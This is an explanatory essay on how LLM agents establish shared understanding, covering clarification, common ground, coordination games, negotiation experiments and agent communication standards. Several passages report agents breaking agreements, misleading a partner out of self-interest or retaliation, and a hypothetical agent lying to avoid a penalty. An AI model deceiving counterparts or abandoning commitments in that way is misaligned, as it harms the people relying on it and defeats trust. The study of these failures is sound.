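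The value of asking also depends on the question. If a chance e of error remains after the answer, asking is worthwhile only when (1 − p − e)L > c. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) observes that developers train LLMs mainly to answer questions, not to judge when to ask one, and that the models tend to ask safe, generic questions. "Could you give me more details?" may leave the hospital's agent nearly as uncertain as before, whereas "Do you want us to send a van today?" would settle the force of the message.

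### Do LLM agents ask?

*Dialogue is the Plan* (İnan, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026), a short paper from the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, describes one agent telling another, "Schedule it for 2 PM." The second replies "Confirmed", but the two have different time zones in mind. The paper attributes such misunderstandings to designs in which an agent plans privately and uses language only to give instructions and report results. It proposes that agents plan jointly through dialogue, with asking as one of the actions they can plan, and that an agent seek clarification whenever its uncertainty about a partner's intent passes a threshold. The inequality above suggests a threshold of c/L for the chance of error.

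İnan and colleagues argue against making agents spell everything out in advance. People often leave things vague because misunderstandings are easy to sort out later, and rigid message formats lose this advantage. The paper reports no experiments of its own. Its figure for how badly models handle ambiguity dates from 2023, when GPT-4 produced 60% fewer correct disambiguations than people. The proposal also assumes good faith, so it doesn't cover a supplier that is vague on purpose.

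Newer evidence shows that models differ widely in how often they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models a tool for asking the user questions and ran each 100 times on office tasks with important information missing. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through the task on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked its first at 50%. By then, a purchasing agent might already have sent the van. Newer models have since replaced all three. In the tests with duplicate reservations, the newest models nearly always held back when they could see that a second record might exist.

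Drawing implicatures is a separate skill. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models recognise an implicature and whether they give it up once the speaker cancels it. Agents that keep records need to do both. An agent that has noted "feeding pump not ready", for example, needs to remove the note when the supplier says it is still checking. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) examines asymmetries between how models behave as listeners and as speakers. If a model reads hints more precisely than it gives them, two copies of it could form the mismatched pair in the table above, a careless speaker and an overconfident listener.

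Huang and colleagues give the most detailed account of how incomplete instructions affect agents. They took 48 tasks, such as setting directory permissions or writing a report from access logs, and made the goal, context or constraints of each one either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models, each in four harnesses (the software that supplies a model's context and tools), for a total of 20,160 runs. Unclear goals cut the share of completed tasks by 57 percentage points. Unclear context made agents use about 66,600 more tokens per run without making them more successful. Unclear constraints reduced the share of completed tasks by only 2 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73 points.

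These figures overstate some of the failures. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask about its goal counted as not having finished. The researchers also held agents to rules that had been removed from the instructions, which an agent could obey only by luck or unusual caution. To estimate how much answers would have helped, they replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with the average result for the same task, model and harness under complete instructions. This eliminated much of the shortfall in finished work, but most of the broken constraints remained. How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model, so a developer may be able to change an agent's habits without retraining it.

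Grice's maxim of Quantity may explain why missing constraints are hard to catch. A cooperative speaker would normally mention an important restriction, so an agent can reasonably take silence as permission. If a manager tells the hospital's agent to get a pump by Friday and forgets to add that large orders need approval, the instruction looks complete and the agent has no reason to ask.

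## Common ground: knowing that the other has understood

A clear answer settles the doubt of the agent that asked, but the agent that answered may not know whether its answer arrived or made sense. This is how the supplier's agent and the hospital's agent could understand each other and still both wait. They lacked common ground, which is what the parties to an exchange all assume and believe the others assume too.

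### Shared information and common ground

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) uses two emails to show how common ground differs from what each person knows separately. Betty writes to Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men know her plans, but neither knows that the other does. If she had sent one email addressed to both, her visit would be common ground between them. A supplier could create the same problem by telling a hospital's purchasing agent and its ward agent separately that the pump is ready. Both would know, but the ward agent couldn't count on the purchasing agent to send a van, because it wouldn't know that the purchasing agent had been told.

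In the best-known definition, from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's *Common Ground* (2002), a proposition is common ground in a group if all members accept it for the purpose of the conversation, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe this, and so on. Accepting a proposition means treating it as true for some reason, and belief is only the simplest reason. For example, Alice tells Bob at a party that "the man drinking a martini" is a philosopher. Bob knows that the glass contains mineral water, but he can see whom she means, so he doesn't correct her. For the rest of the conversation, it is common ground that the man is drinking a martini, although Bob doesn't believe it.

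Common ground can therefore be false. Speakers also have to act on what they think is common ground, and they may be wrong. Stalnaker calls the context of a conversation defective when the parties take different things for granted. They may not notice, as with the pump that a nurse ordered by telephone. If they do, repair (any move that detects or corrects a misunderstanding) is often easy. When Alice looks at Bob's baby daughter and asks "how old is he?", Bob can reply that she is ten months old. Repair is harder when Alice gestures vaguely towards several women and says that "she" is the senior senator from California. Bob can tell that Alice thinks it is obvious which woman she means, but he doesn't know which. He can neither correct her nor go along with her, so he has to ask.

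### How people establish common ground

Stalnaker's definition leaves open how people reach this state. In *Grounding in Communication*, the psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991) extend Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's account of reference to conversation in general. They call the process of establishing common ground "grounding". A speaker first presents an utterance. The listener then accepts it by giving evidence of having understood, or starts a repair. In one of their recorded conversations, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers "no". Clark and Brennan argue that Alan has not managed to ask his question until Barbara has shown that she understands it.

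The two don't need perfect understanding. Their standard is that both believe the listener has understood well enough for current purposes.

A listener may not notice that anyone spoke, may notice but mishear, or may hear correctly but not understand. An automatic delivery receipt addresses only the earlier failures, not the failure to understand.

People also want positive evidence that they have been understood, beyond the absence of complaints. Clark and Brennan list three common kinds: acknowledgements such as "uh huh", continued attention, and a next turn that fits what came before. The next turn is excellent evidence because it shows how the listener took the words. When Groucho Marx says "I want you to meet Mr. Jones" and Chico replies "Awright, where should I meet him?", the misunderstanding is obvious at once. If the hospital's agent answers the pump message with "OK", the supplier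 learns very little. The reply "Our van will collect pump 20417 at three" shows which pump the agent means and that it took the message as a request to collect.

In practice, the next turn in a conversation both accepts the previous one and moves the conversation on. This keeps speakers from having to acknowledge each other's acknowledgements for ever, even though each acknowledgement is itself an utterance that someone has to understand. In one of the recordings, a clerk reads out "F six two", the caller repeats it, the clerk says "yes" and the caller says thank you.

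How much evidence people seek that they have been understood depends on what is at stake. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back more than 70% of the time, because one wrong digit would have made it useless. An expert teaching a novice to assemble a pump described a spout as "the little one that looks like the end of an oil can", and went on only after the novice said "okay". The parties may also set different standards. A father may keep testing whether his five-year-old has understood an instruction long after the child is satisfied.

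Clark and Brennan think that people try to minimise the work they do together, which is why they will risk a rough description and fix it later. What counts as work depends on the medium. In conversation, saying "uh huh" takes almost no effort. By email, the sender can revise and the receiver can reread, but neither can see whether the other is paying attention, and replying takes more effort. Agents are much like people writing emails, except that adding a few words takes them very little effort, so the hospital's agent can repeat the whole order in its reply, which few people would bother to do.

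Early chat models checked and signalled understanding much less often than people. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) compared GPT-3.5's turns in simulated conversations with people's turns in the original conversations. The model produced 64.3% fewer follow-ups and 83.4% fewer acknowledgements. In two of the three collections of conversations, one on emotional support and one on persuasion, it never asked for clarification. It also rarely did any of these things at the points where people did. In the emotional support conversations, GPT-4 also did them significantly less often than people.

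The shortage of acknowledgements may not matter much, because a reply that carries out the request correctly is better evidence of understanding than "I see". The missing clarifications are more worrying. Those models are now several generations old, and the newest ones did well in the tests with duplicate reservations. But those tests measured whether an agent acts on its own doubt, and an agent can do that well without ever checking whether its partner has understood.

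### Why no number of confirmations is enough

Two people arranging to meet at a restaurant over an unreliable email connection may need several messages before they are sure enough to treat the plan as settled. Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, adds that one of them may telephone if no reply comes. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, analysed what happens when the parties insist on certainty.

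Write Eφ for "everyone knows φ", E²φ for "everyone knows that everyone knows φ", and so on. A fact φ is common knowledge when every level holds:

Cφ = Eφ and E²φ and E³φ and …

Stalnaker's definition of common ground also has infinitely many levels, but they consist of acceptance and belief, which, unlike knowledge, can be mistaken. Critics doubt that people hold infinitely many beliefs about each other, so some philosophers stop at about three levels. The philosopher David Lewis required only reasons to hold these beliefs, and people can have such reasons without working through them all.

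The higher levels can make a practical difference, as Halpern and Moses show with a well-known puzzle. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Both therefore know that at least one of them is muddy. Their father repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy, and both keep saying no. If he first announces that at least one of them is muddy, both still say no the first time he asks. Alice then reasons that if her own forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and said yes at once. She concludes that she is muddy and says yes the second time, as does Bob. Both already knew what their father announced, but until he spoke, Alice didn't know that Bob knew it.

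A public announcement creates common knowledge immediately, but messages over an unreliable channel do not. The coordinated attack problem shows why this matters. Two generals are camped on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, and whichever attacks alone loses. They have no prior plan and can communicate only through a messenger who may be captured. Neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. General A sends "Let's attack at dawn", and the messenger gets through. A doesn't know this, so B sends a confirmation. B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, so A has to confirm that, and so on.

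Halpern and Moses prove by induction that no number of delivered messages is enough:

1. With no messages delivered, B doesn't know about the plan, so the generals can't attack together.
2. Assume that k messages are not enough, and suppose that k + 1 were.
3. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived.
4. Since the generals always attack together or not at all, the other general must attack even if the last message gets lost.
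5. The last message therefore makes no difference, and k messages would have been enough, which contradicts step 2.

Each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge, but a guaranteed joint attack requires every level. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* separates this result into two theorems. The first is that the arrival of a message can never become common knowledge on a channel that may lose messages. The second is that whenever the generals attack under a protocol that guarantees coordination, the attack must be common knowledge between them.

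There are two ways to get around these theorems, one for each. The first is to use a different channel. Halpern and Moses point out that if several processors share one memory, and know only what is in it, then anything one of them knows is common knowledge. A supplier and a hospital that use the same order page come close to this, but if each reads the page over a network, neither can be sure that the other has seen the latest entry. The second is to settle for a weaker kind of shared knowledge. Many tasks only require both parties to act eventually, or within a fixed time of each other, and Halpern and Moses show that the weaker kinds of knowledge these tasks need are often attainable. Collecting a pump is usually such a task, since it does little harm if the van arrives an hour after the pump is ready.

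### The electronic mail game

When common knowledge is impossible, even a long chain of confirmations can be a poor substitute. *The Electronic Mail Game*, by the economist Ariel Rubinstein (1989), gives an example in which two players have to choose between two actions, but only one of them learns which action is right.

Suppose that the hospital has an old pump on ward 3. If the new one is ready, the supplier should deliver it at six in the morning and the hospital should disconnect the old one at the same time. If the new pump is delayed, both should wait. Only the supplier knows which is the case, and there is a 40% chance that the pump is ready. With Rubinstein's payoff structure, the two might receive:

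| What they do | Pump delayed | Pump ready |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 1 each | 0 each |
| Both go ahead | 0 each | 1 each |
| Only one goes ahead | −2 for that one, 0 for the other | −2 for that one, 0 for the other |

When the pump is ready, the supplier's computer automatically sends a message. The hospital's computer automatically confirms it, the supplier's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost. Each agent sees how many messages its own computer has sent, then decides what to do.

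If the pump is delayed, the supplier waits. If the hospital receives nothing, the pump is almost certainly delayed (99.3%), so the hospital waits too.

Now suppose that the supplier's computer has sent one message and received no confirmation. Either the message got lost, or it arrived and the confirmation got lost. With a loss rate of ε, the probability that the message itself got lost is

ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1 / (2 − ε),

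which is 50.25% when ε is 1%. In that case the hospital waits. Even if the hospital would go ahead in the other case, a supplier that goes ahead can expect at most 0.4975 − 2 × 0.5025, or about −0.51. It does better to wait and receive at least 0.

If the hospital has confirmed the first message and heard nothing more, it can work out that its confirmation is slightly more likely than not to have been lost, in which case the supplier is waiting. So the hospital waits too. The same reasoning applies however many messages get through. When the pump is ready, there is a 90% chance that at least ten messages get through, yet two rational agents will leave the old pump in place, just as they would if they couldn't communicate.

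Rubinstein calls the example paradoxical. *Faulty Communication* finds that the result still holds with more realistic message timing and in some arrangements with more than two players.

### When being fairly sure is enough

The automatic confirmations cause much of the trouble. Suppose the supplier's computer sends one message and the hospital's computer sends no confirmation. A supplier with a ready pump then learns nothing from the lack of a reply. It believes there is a 99% chance that the message arrived, so if the hospital acts on the message, going ahead earns the supplier 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97 on average, compared with 0 for waiting. The hospital goes ahead if it receives the message, because it knows that the supplier will. They succeed 99% of the time when the pump is ready.

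With one confirmation and a rule that nobody replies to it, they can still succeed 98% of the time. In general, a fixed number of messages works because whoever sends the last one presumes that it arrived. In an open-ended exchange, the sender can't presume this, because silence always means that a message was lost.

In 1989 the game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a graded substitute for common knowledge. A fact is common p-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least p, everyone gives a probability of at least p to everyone believing it that strongly, and so on at every level. When p is high enough, players can act much as they would with common knowledge. Once a single message that needs no confirmation has arrived, its arrival is common belief at the 99% level. In the electronic mail game, an agent waiting for a reply gives only about a 50% probability to its last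 message having arrived, so its confidence in the next level of knowledge is also about 50%, however many levels the agents have already reached.

As in the Stag Hunt, how high p has to be depends on the payoffs. If going ahead together earns M and going ahead alone costs L, an agent should go ahead when the probability that the other will do so exceeds

L / (L + M).

This threshold is two-thirds with the payoffs in the table, but 99% if going ahead alone has a payoff of −99, as it might if disconnecting the old pump put a patient at risk. Clark and Brennan's standard of "enough for current purposes" likewise becomes stricter when acting on a misunderstanding would do more harm.

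*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* reaches a similar conclusion with a mediator who informs both players in the same way. If messages seldom fail, a player who hears the news can expect that the other has heard it too, so neither needs a long chain of confirmations. With the pump payoffs, and if messages fail independently, the players could coordinate as long as fewer than one message in three got lost.

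A supplier and a hospital should therefore agree in advance which message will be the last, and use stricter measures only for changeovers that could harm someone.

### Agents that agree and then do something else

In these games, each agent acts on its beliefs and is unsure only about what the other believes. Even when LLM agents agree on what to do, they don't always do it. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) studied this in 720 negotiation games of four rounds each. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, each paired with itself and with the others.

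Two agents buy from a shared stock of materials such as wood, stone and gold. Each has its own budget and three private projects, which need particular materials and earn points. Before buying, each agent can send the other up to five messages. They then submit their purchases at the same time. If their combined order for any material exceeds the stock, neither earns anything that round.

The researchers varied how far the agents' goals conflicted, which they measured by comparing the most a pair could earn together with the sum of what each could earn alone. In one scenario with strong conflict, both agents needed stone, and there were only ten pieces. Either agent could earn 27 points by taking nine pieces, but the other could then earn at most 2, so the pair could earn at most 29. If they took five pieces each, they earned 9 and 13. Taking turns to have nine pieces would have given each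 agent 29 points over two rounds, more than either would have earned by splitting the stone equally both times. But across all the games in which the projects stayed the same, agents seldom took turns. The higher earner changed between consecutive rounds only 16.3% of the time, and changed every round in only 2.2% of the four-round games.

Poor planning by the individual models doesn't explain such results, because Yao and colleagues used only scenarios that every model could solve alone at the first attempt when it had all the information. To find out how much talk helped, they also had pairs of the same model play without messages. The table gives what each pair earned as a share of the most it could have earned:

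| Conflict between goals | Without talk | With talk |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 18.0% | 63.2% |
| Moderate | 29.0% | 75.3% |
| None | 56.8% | 87.2% |

Talking helped even when the agents' goals didn't conflict, because several plans could be equally good and the agents had to choose compatible parts of them. When conflict was strong, pairs of different models did no worse than pairs of the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini earned 79.8% of the maximum together, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 63.7% when paired with itself and GPT-5 mini earned 68.2%.

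In the most informative test, Yao and colleagues ran 120 games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, giving both agents a full description of each other's projects before they started talking. A language model judge also read the transcripts and labelled rounds in which the agents had incompatible pictures of the situation ("misaligned mental models") or in which an agent broke a public commitment without warning ("agreement abandonment").

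| Outcome | Projects private | Projects visible to both |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for more than the supply | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Reached the best joint result | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Misaligned mental models | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| Agreement abandonment | 14.8% | 13.8% |

The extra information almost eliminated misunderstandings about the situation, but agents broke their commitments about as often as before. This is good evidence that the two problems are separate. A hospital and a supplier that knew everything about each other's orders could still agree to act at six o'clock and then act at different times.

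The design of the game probably explains part of the drop from 37.5% to 1.0%. Both agents' projects had the same names, "project_a" to "project_c", but different requirements. In one transcript, an agent says that project_c needs two pieces of stone, its partner replies that it needs five pieces of gold, and each treats its own instructions as correct. This is referential ambiguity, as when an order number stands for different pumps in two systems. Seeing both lists side by side would resolve it.

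It is less clear why agents abandoned agreements. In one game, an agent proposed taking two pieces of stone and eight of wood, leaving its partner eight of stone and two of wood. The partner accepted. The first agent then worked out that with ten pieces of wood it could run its best project twice and earn 18 points instead of 9, so it asked for all ten. With the partner's two, the requests came to 12 pieces of wood when there were only ten, and both agents earned nothing.

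Yao and colleagues call this "proposer amnesia" and suggest that the model failed to connect the agreed quantities with its later decision. The agent's private notes partly support this, since they don't mention the agreement about wood. But they do mention the stone "as discussed", and the agent had a motive to take more than its share. In another game, an agent noted privately that its partner had lied to it, said it was leaning towards fibre, and then bought mostly silicon. Promises broken through forgetting, temptation or retaliation can all get the same label, but whether a broken promise was also a lie depends on what the agent intended when it made the promise.

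The instructions may have encouraged some of this. They told each agent to maximise its own reward, and the sample reply showing the required format included the private thought "I should bluff." A purchasing agent instructed to keep its agreements might behave better.

The labels are also rough. The judge counted one-sided statements such as "I'm leaning toward focusing on stone" as commitments, so some cases labeled as abandoned agreements were never agreements. In a check on 40 rounds, the judge matched human annotators moderately well, scoring 0.53 for misaligned mental models and 0.63 for abandoned agreements on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The full-transparency test covered only one pair of models, both small.

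Newer models may do better. In a smaller set of games against itself, Qwen 3.6 Plus reached the best joint result in 79.2% of rounds without conflict and 63.9% with moderate conflict, compared with 43.8% in both cases for Qwen 3.5 Flash. The problem also occurs outside artificial games. Yao and colleagues cite work by Khatua and colleagues in which pairs of coding agents did 30% worse than agents working alone, partly because of vague messages and broken commitments.

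### Repairing what nobody notices

The agents in these games were good at repairing failures they could see. After asking for too much and earning nothing, they repeated the same purchases only 0.6% of the time, and they earned some reward in the next round 83.3% of the time. Sometimes they caught a mistake before buying. In one game, an agent misunderstood what its partner's project needed and proposed a split on that basis. The partner gave the correct requirements and suggested another split, the first agent accepted, and they reached the best joint result.

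They were worse at improving a valid but poor plan. In games where the projects stayed the same, agents repeated such a plan unchanged 29.2% of the time. Letting agents see each other's projects raised the rate from 23.1% to 46.7% in the pair tested. Yao and colleagues suggest that agents with full information settled on a plan early and then treated it as final.

Telling agents to think more about their partner did not reliably help. The share of rounds with the best joint result rose from 20.7% to 28.8% when the researchers told Qwen 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to begin by exchanging their project details, but fell to 16.3% when the researchers told them to reason about each other's goals instead. The test had only 20 games, so the exact figures mean little, but the contrast fits Clark and Brennan's account, in which people establish common ground by getting evidence from each other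 and not just by thinking harder.

After each round, an agent saw its own reward and what its partner had bought, but not what the two could have earned, so it had little reason to suspect a problem. Similarly, a hospital whose agent takes "ready" to mean "ready tomorrow" would have little reason to suspect a problem if the right pump arrived a day late every time.

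## Agent languages and protocols that define meaning in advance

The hospital's agent would have had no reason to take "ready" to mean "ready tomorrow" if both agents had followed a standard that defined the word. In the 1990s, researchers tried to provide this kind of certainty by designing agent communication languages, which defined in advance the types of message agents could send and the conditions for sending each type.

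### KQML

The first of these languages to spread beyond a single project was the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML). It came out of the Knowledge Sharing Effort, a research programme that began around 1990 with US government funding and aimed to let programs such as databases and expert systems share knowledge. According to Labrou and Finin's *History, State of the Art and Challenges for Agent Communication Languages*, the programme's members divided the work into three layers. One language expressed the facts, an ontology defined the terms used in them, and KQML expressed what the sender was doing with those facts.

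KQML borrowed the idea of force from the theory of speech acts. Every message starts with a label, called a performative, such as "tell" or "ask-one". The pump message might look like this:

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Performative | tell | Marks the message as a report |
| Sender | supplier-agent | Identifies who is speaking |
| Receiver | hospital-agent | Identifies who should listen |
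| Content | (READY PUMP-20417) | Gives the fact |
| Language | Prolog | Tells the receiver how to read the content |
| Ontology | ward-equipment | Points to the definition of READY |

This deals with several of the hospital's problems, because the agent can see that the message is a report, which pump it concerns and where to look up "ready". But KQML software ignores the content field except to find where it ends, so it will deliver the message without reporting an error even if the two sides interpret the ontology's entry for READY differently.

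At first, KQML had no formal account of what its performatives meant. Labrou and Finin later set conditions for using each one. An agent may "tell" another agent something only if it believes the statement and knows that the other agent wants to know it. The supplier's agent would therefore break the rules by announcing the pump before the hospital had asked about it. Labrou and Finin suggest adding a performative, "proactive-tell", for unsolicited news.

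The only result they specify for "tell" is that the hospital's agent knows that the supplier's agent believes the pump is ready. The hospital's agent can decide for itself whether the pump is ready.

### FIPA's sincerity condition

The main rival to KQML came from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body whose members included Siemens, Hitachi and France Telecom. Its messages looked almost exactly like KQML's, but it defined their meaning in a logic of belief, uncertainty, desire and intention. When agent i informs agent j of a fact φ, the definition has two parts:

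Precondition: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

Intended effect: Bⱼφ

Bᵢφ means that i believes φ, Bifⱼφ means that j believes either φ or its negation, and Uifⱼφ means that j is unsure about φ but leans one way. So the sender must believe φ and must not believe that the receiver already has a view on it, though the sender need not be certain that the receiver has no view. By sending the message, the sender intends the receiver to come to believe φ too.

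Compliance depends only on the precondition. The supplier's agent therefore breaks the standard if it lies, but neither agent breaks it if the hospital's agent doesn't believe the message. FIPA thus made sincerity part of the definition of informing, whereas Austin had held that an insincere act abuses the procedure but still takes effect.

The second half of the precondition causes trouble even among honest agents. Suppose the two agents have agreed on delivery at three o'clock, and the supplier's agent wants to close the conversation with "So, three o'clock." It believes that the hospital's agent already believes this, so it may not use "inform". The rule therefore forbids the kind of repetition that people use to check that they have understood each other.

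Labrou and Finin conclude that exact translation between KQML and FIPA's language is impossible in general. An agent uses FIPA's "inform" to make the receiver believe something, such as that a pump is ready, but uses KQML's "tell" only to make the receiver aware that the sender believes it. The sender can approximate "tell" in FIPA's language by informing the receiver that "I believe the pump is ready".

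### Singh's objection

In 1998 Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, argued that this whole approach was a mistake. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A standard for agents from different makers is useful only if someone can test whether an agent complies with it. Otherwise, when an exchange breaks down, nobody can work out which agent was at fault.
2. FIPA's conditions for sending a message refer to the sender's beliefs and intentions.
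3. An outside observer can't establish what these are. Even the full design of a program doesn't settle the matter, because no theory assigns a unique set of beliefs to every program.
4. Nobody can therefore test whether an agent complies.
5. The language also requires agents to be sincere. In commerce and negotiation, an agent can't assume this about the other side, so it can't rely on the language there.

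The third premise needs a small qualification. Singh accepts in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* that contradictions can sometimes reveal what an agent believes. If the supplier's agent tells the hospital that the pump is ready and a minute later tells a courier that it isn't, at least one of the messages was probably insincere. A consistent liar leaves no such evidence, though, so an observer might catch an agent breaking the rule but could never certify that it had kept it.

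The last step is less secure, because agents could use FIPA's labels while ignoring the requirement of sincerity that came with them, just as people negotiate in English although some of them lie. Developers did more or less this. JADE, a widely used toolkit for building agents, provided message types based on FIPA's but left out the conditions on belief. Labrou and Finin had already noticed that "using KQML" had come to mean formatting messages and putting them in a queue. Programmers wrote the rest according to their own sense of what each label meant, so even systems that used the same language often couldn't work together.

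Specialists eventually accepted Singh's main point. In *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2011), nine researchers with otherwise different views agree that FIPA's definitions don't suit open systems, where independent parties supply the agents. Two of them, Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis, recall that FIPA asked for alternatives in about 2001 but adopted the belief-based version as its standard a few years later. Jones and Artikis want any future language to cope with deceit as well as cooperation.

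### Reading knowledge off a program

Michael Wooldridge, another computer scientist, stated the problem formally in 1998 and proposed a solution the following year. *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (Wooldridge, 1999) defines the task as determining whether a program πᵢ always obeys a language's rules about when an agent may send each message. Computer scientists already had methods for proving that a program meets a specification, but they couldn't apply them to FIPA's language because nobody knew how to tell when a program had a belief of the kind FIPA described.

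Wooldridge's remedy is to replace belief with a notion of knowledge that has a definite meaning for any program. A program's state consists of the line it has reached and the values of its variables. If two moments find the program in the same state, it has no way to tell them apart. The program then knows φ, written Kᵢφ, if φ is true at every moment at which it is in its present state. The rule for informing becomes

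doᵢ(informᵢ,ⱼ(φ)) ⇒ Kᵢφ,

which means that whenever agent i informs agent j of φ, i knows φ.

Suppose the supplier's program sets a variable called "certified" to 1 when an inspector files a certificate, and announces the pump only when the variable is 1. If an inspector can later withdraw the certificate without changing the variable, the program may be in the same state whether or not the pump is certified. The program then doesn't count as knowing that the pump is certified, so its announcement breaks the rule. If every withdrawal immediately resets the variable, the announcement can satisfy the rule.

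Wooldridge illustrates the method with an eight-line program. It sets x to 5, commits to not announcing that x is above 6 until x equals 7, adds 1 to x until it reaches 7, and then makes the announcement. The program also contains the false message "x is not 5", but it always skips that line. To show that the program complies, a verifier has to work out which lines the program can reach and what is true at each one.

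The verifier needs access to the program's text, its variables and their starting values, and an account of how the other programs in the system behave. A supplier is unlikely to give all of that to a customer. Even if it did, the hospital would also need assurance that the program it had examined was the one sending the messages.

The new condition also differs slightly from sincerity, because a program can know, in this sense, only what is true. An agent that honestly repeats an out-of-date stock list therefore breaks Wooldridge's rule, although it keeps FIPA's. But the verifier no longer has to guess at the agent's mental state.

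An LLM agent raises a further difficulty because its state includes the conversation so far, which keeps growing, so the agent may never be in the same state twice. By Wooldridge's definition, it would then know everything that was true at the time, including facts about pumps it had never heard of. One could avoid this by comparing states across all possible runs of the system, as other theories of knowledge in computer systems do, but the verifier would then have to reason about every conversation that could leave the model with the same text in its context.

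### Messages as public commitments

Singh's solution was to define messages by the commitments they create rather than by the sender's internal state. In an auction, someone who raises a hand has made a bid, whatever they had in mind. Similarly, an agent that sends "inform" takes on a commitment that others can hold it to.

Singh writes C(x, y, p) for a commitment by x, the debtor, to y, the creditor, that p holds. Each commitment exists within a group G, such as the members of an online market, which can have rules about cancelling commitments and penalties for breaking them. Following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, he holds that a speaker makes three claims at once. When the supplier's agent x informs the hospital's agent y that the pump is ready (p), it commits itself to all three:

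- Objective: C(x, y, p). The pump is ready.
- Subjective: C(x, y, xBp). The supplier's agent believes that the pump is ready.
- Practical: C(x, G, inform(x, y, p) ⇝ p). The supplier's agent has good grounds for what it says, so that if it announces a pump as ready, it is.

Other types of message create other commitments. An agent that makes a promise commits itself to making something happen. When the supplier's agent requests a van, it commits itself to the claim that the hospital has agreed to honour such requests. If the hospital has not agreed to this, its agent can challenge the request instead of having to guess whether it was an order.

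Anyone who records the messages can also record the commitments. If the pump is still in pieces when the hospital's van arrives, the supplier's agent has broken its objective commitment, and the hospital can prove this without seeing the supplier's code.

What the hospital can't prove is whether the agent lied. Suppose the supplier's agent sees in its stock list that the pump has no certificate and announces it as ready anyway, to stop a penalty for late delivery. Unknown to the agent, an inspector certified the pump that morning. The agent has kept its objective commitment although it was trying to deceive the hospital. In an honest mistake, the reverse happens:

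| | Pump is ready | Pump is not ready |
|---|---|---|
| Sender believes it is ready | Kept, sincere | Broken, sincere |
| Sender believes it is not ready | Kept, insincere | Broken, insincere |

The record distinguishes the columns but not the rows. Singh includes a commitment to sincerity in the subjective claim, but he concedes that agents can't safely check it in open systems. His approach therefore makes the rest of a message's meaning testable without solving the problem of hidden beliefs. That is enough for many purchases. A hospital that gets a working pump on time, or compensation if it doesn't, may not care what the supplier's agent believed. It has more reason to care when it must act before it can check what the agent said, or when it wants to know whether to trust the agent's next message.

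Commitments also don't settle what the words mean. If the supplier considers a pump "ready" once it is assembled, but the hospital also requires a certificate, they will disagree about whether an assembled pump without one fulfills the commitment. Agents can even disagree about whether a commitment exists. Amit Chopra, in Chopra and colleagues, describes how messages that cross in transit can leave a customer convinced that a merchant owes it a delivery while the merchant thinks it owes nothing.

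Among the other contributors, Frank Dignum objects that a commitment doesn't determine what an agent will do, so the definition of a message still doesn't predict its consequences. Chopra replies that the definition is only meant to establish when an agent has failed to comply. Jones and Artikis doubt that an ordinary assertion is a personal undertaking. When someone says the meat ought to be ready after 90 minutes in the oven, "ought" expresses what one can normally expect, and they think an assertion ought to be true in much the same sense. The difference matters to the hospital mainly if it wants compensation, because if an assertion only indicates what is normally true, nobody automatically owes anything when it turns out to be wrong.

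By 2011 Singh had also given up on a universal language. A price quote may be a report of the last trade on a stock exchange, a firm offer in a shop or the bid to beat in an auction, and no single label covers all three. He proposed that each community define its own messages by a common method. Hospitals and their suppliers could agree that a "pump ready" notice commits the sender to a valid safety certificate and starts the payment period. Such an agreement would fix both the content and the force of the message, but only for agents whose owners had signed up to it.

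### What MCP and A2A specify

The two best-known protocols for LLM agents standardise much less meaning than FIPA tried to. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools and data. A server publishes a list of its tools, each with a description in ordinary language and a schema that formally specifies the inputs the tool accepts. The agent sends a request with an ID number, a method name and the inputs, and gets back a result or an error in a standard format.

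A supplier might offer a tool called "get_order_status" that takes an order number and returns "ready" or "delayed". The schema can ensure that the order number is a string and that the answer is one of those two words, but not that the agent and the tool's builders have the same kind of pump in mind when they use "ready". Yuan and colleagues make the same point about "book_flight", a tool whose schema doesn't define what counts as a booking.

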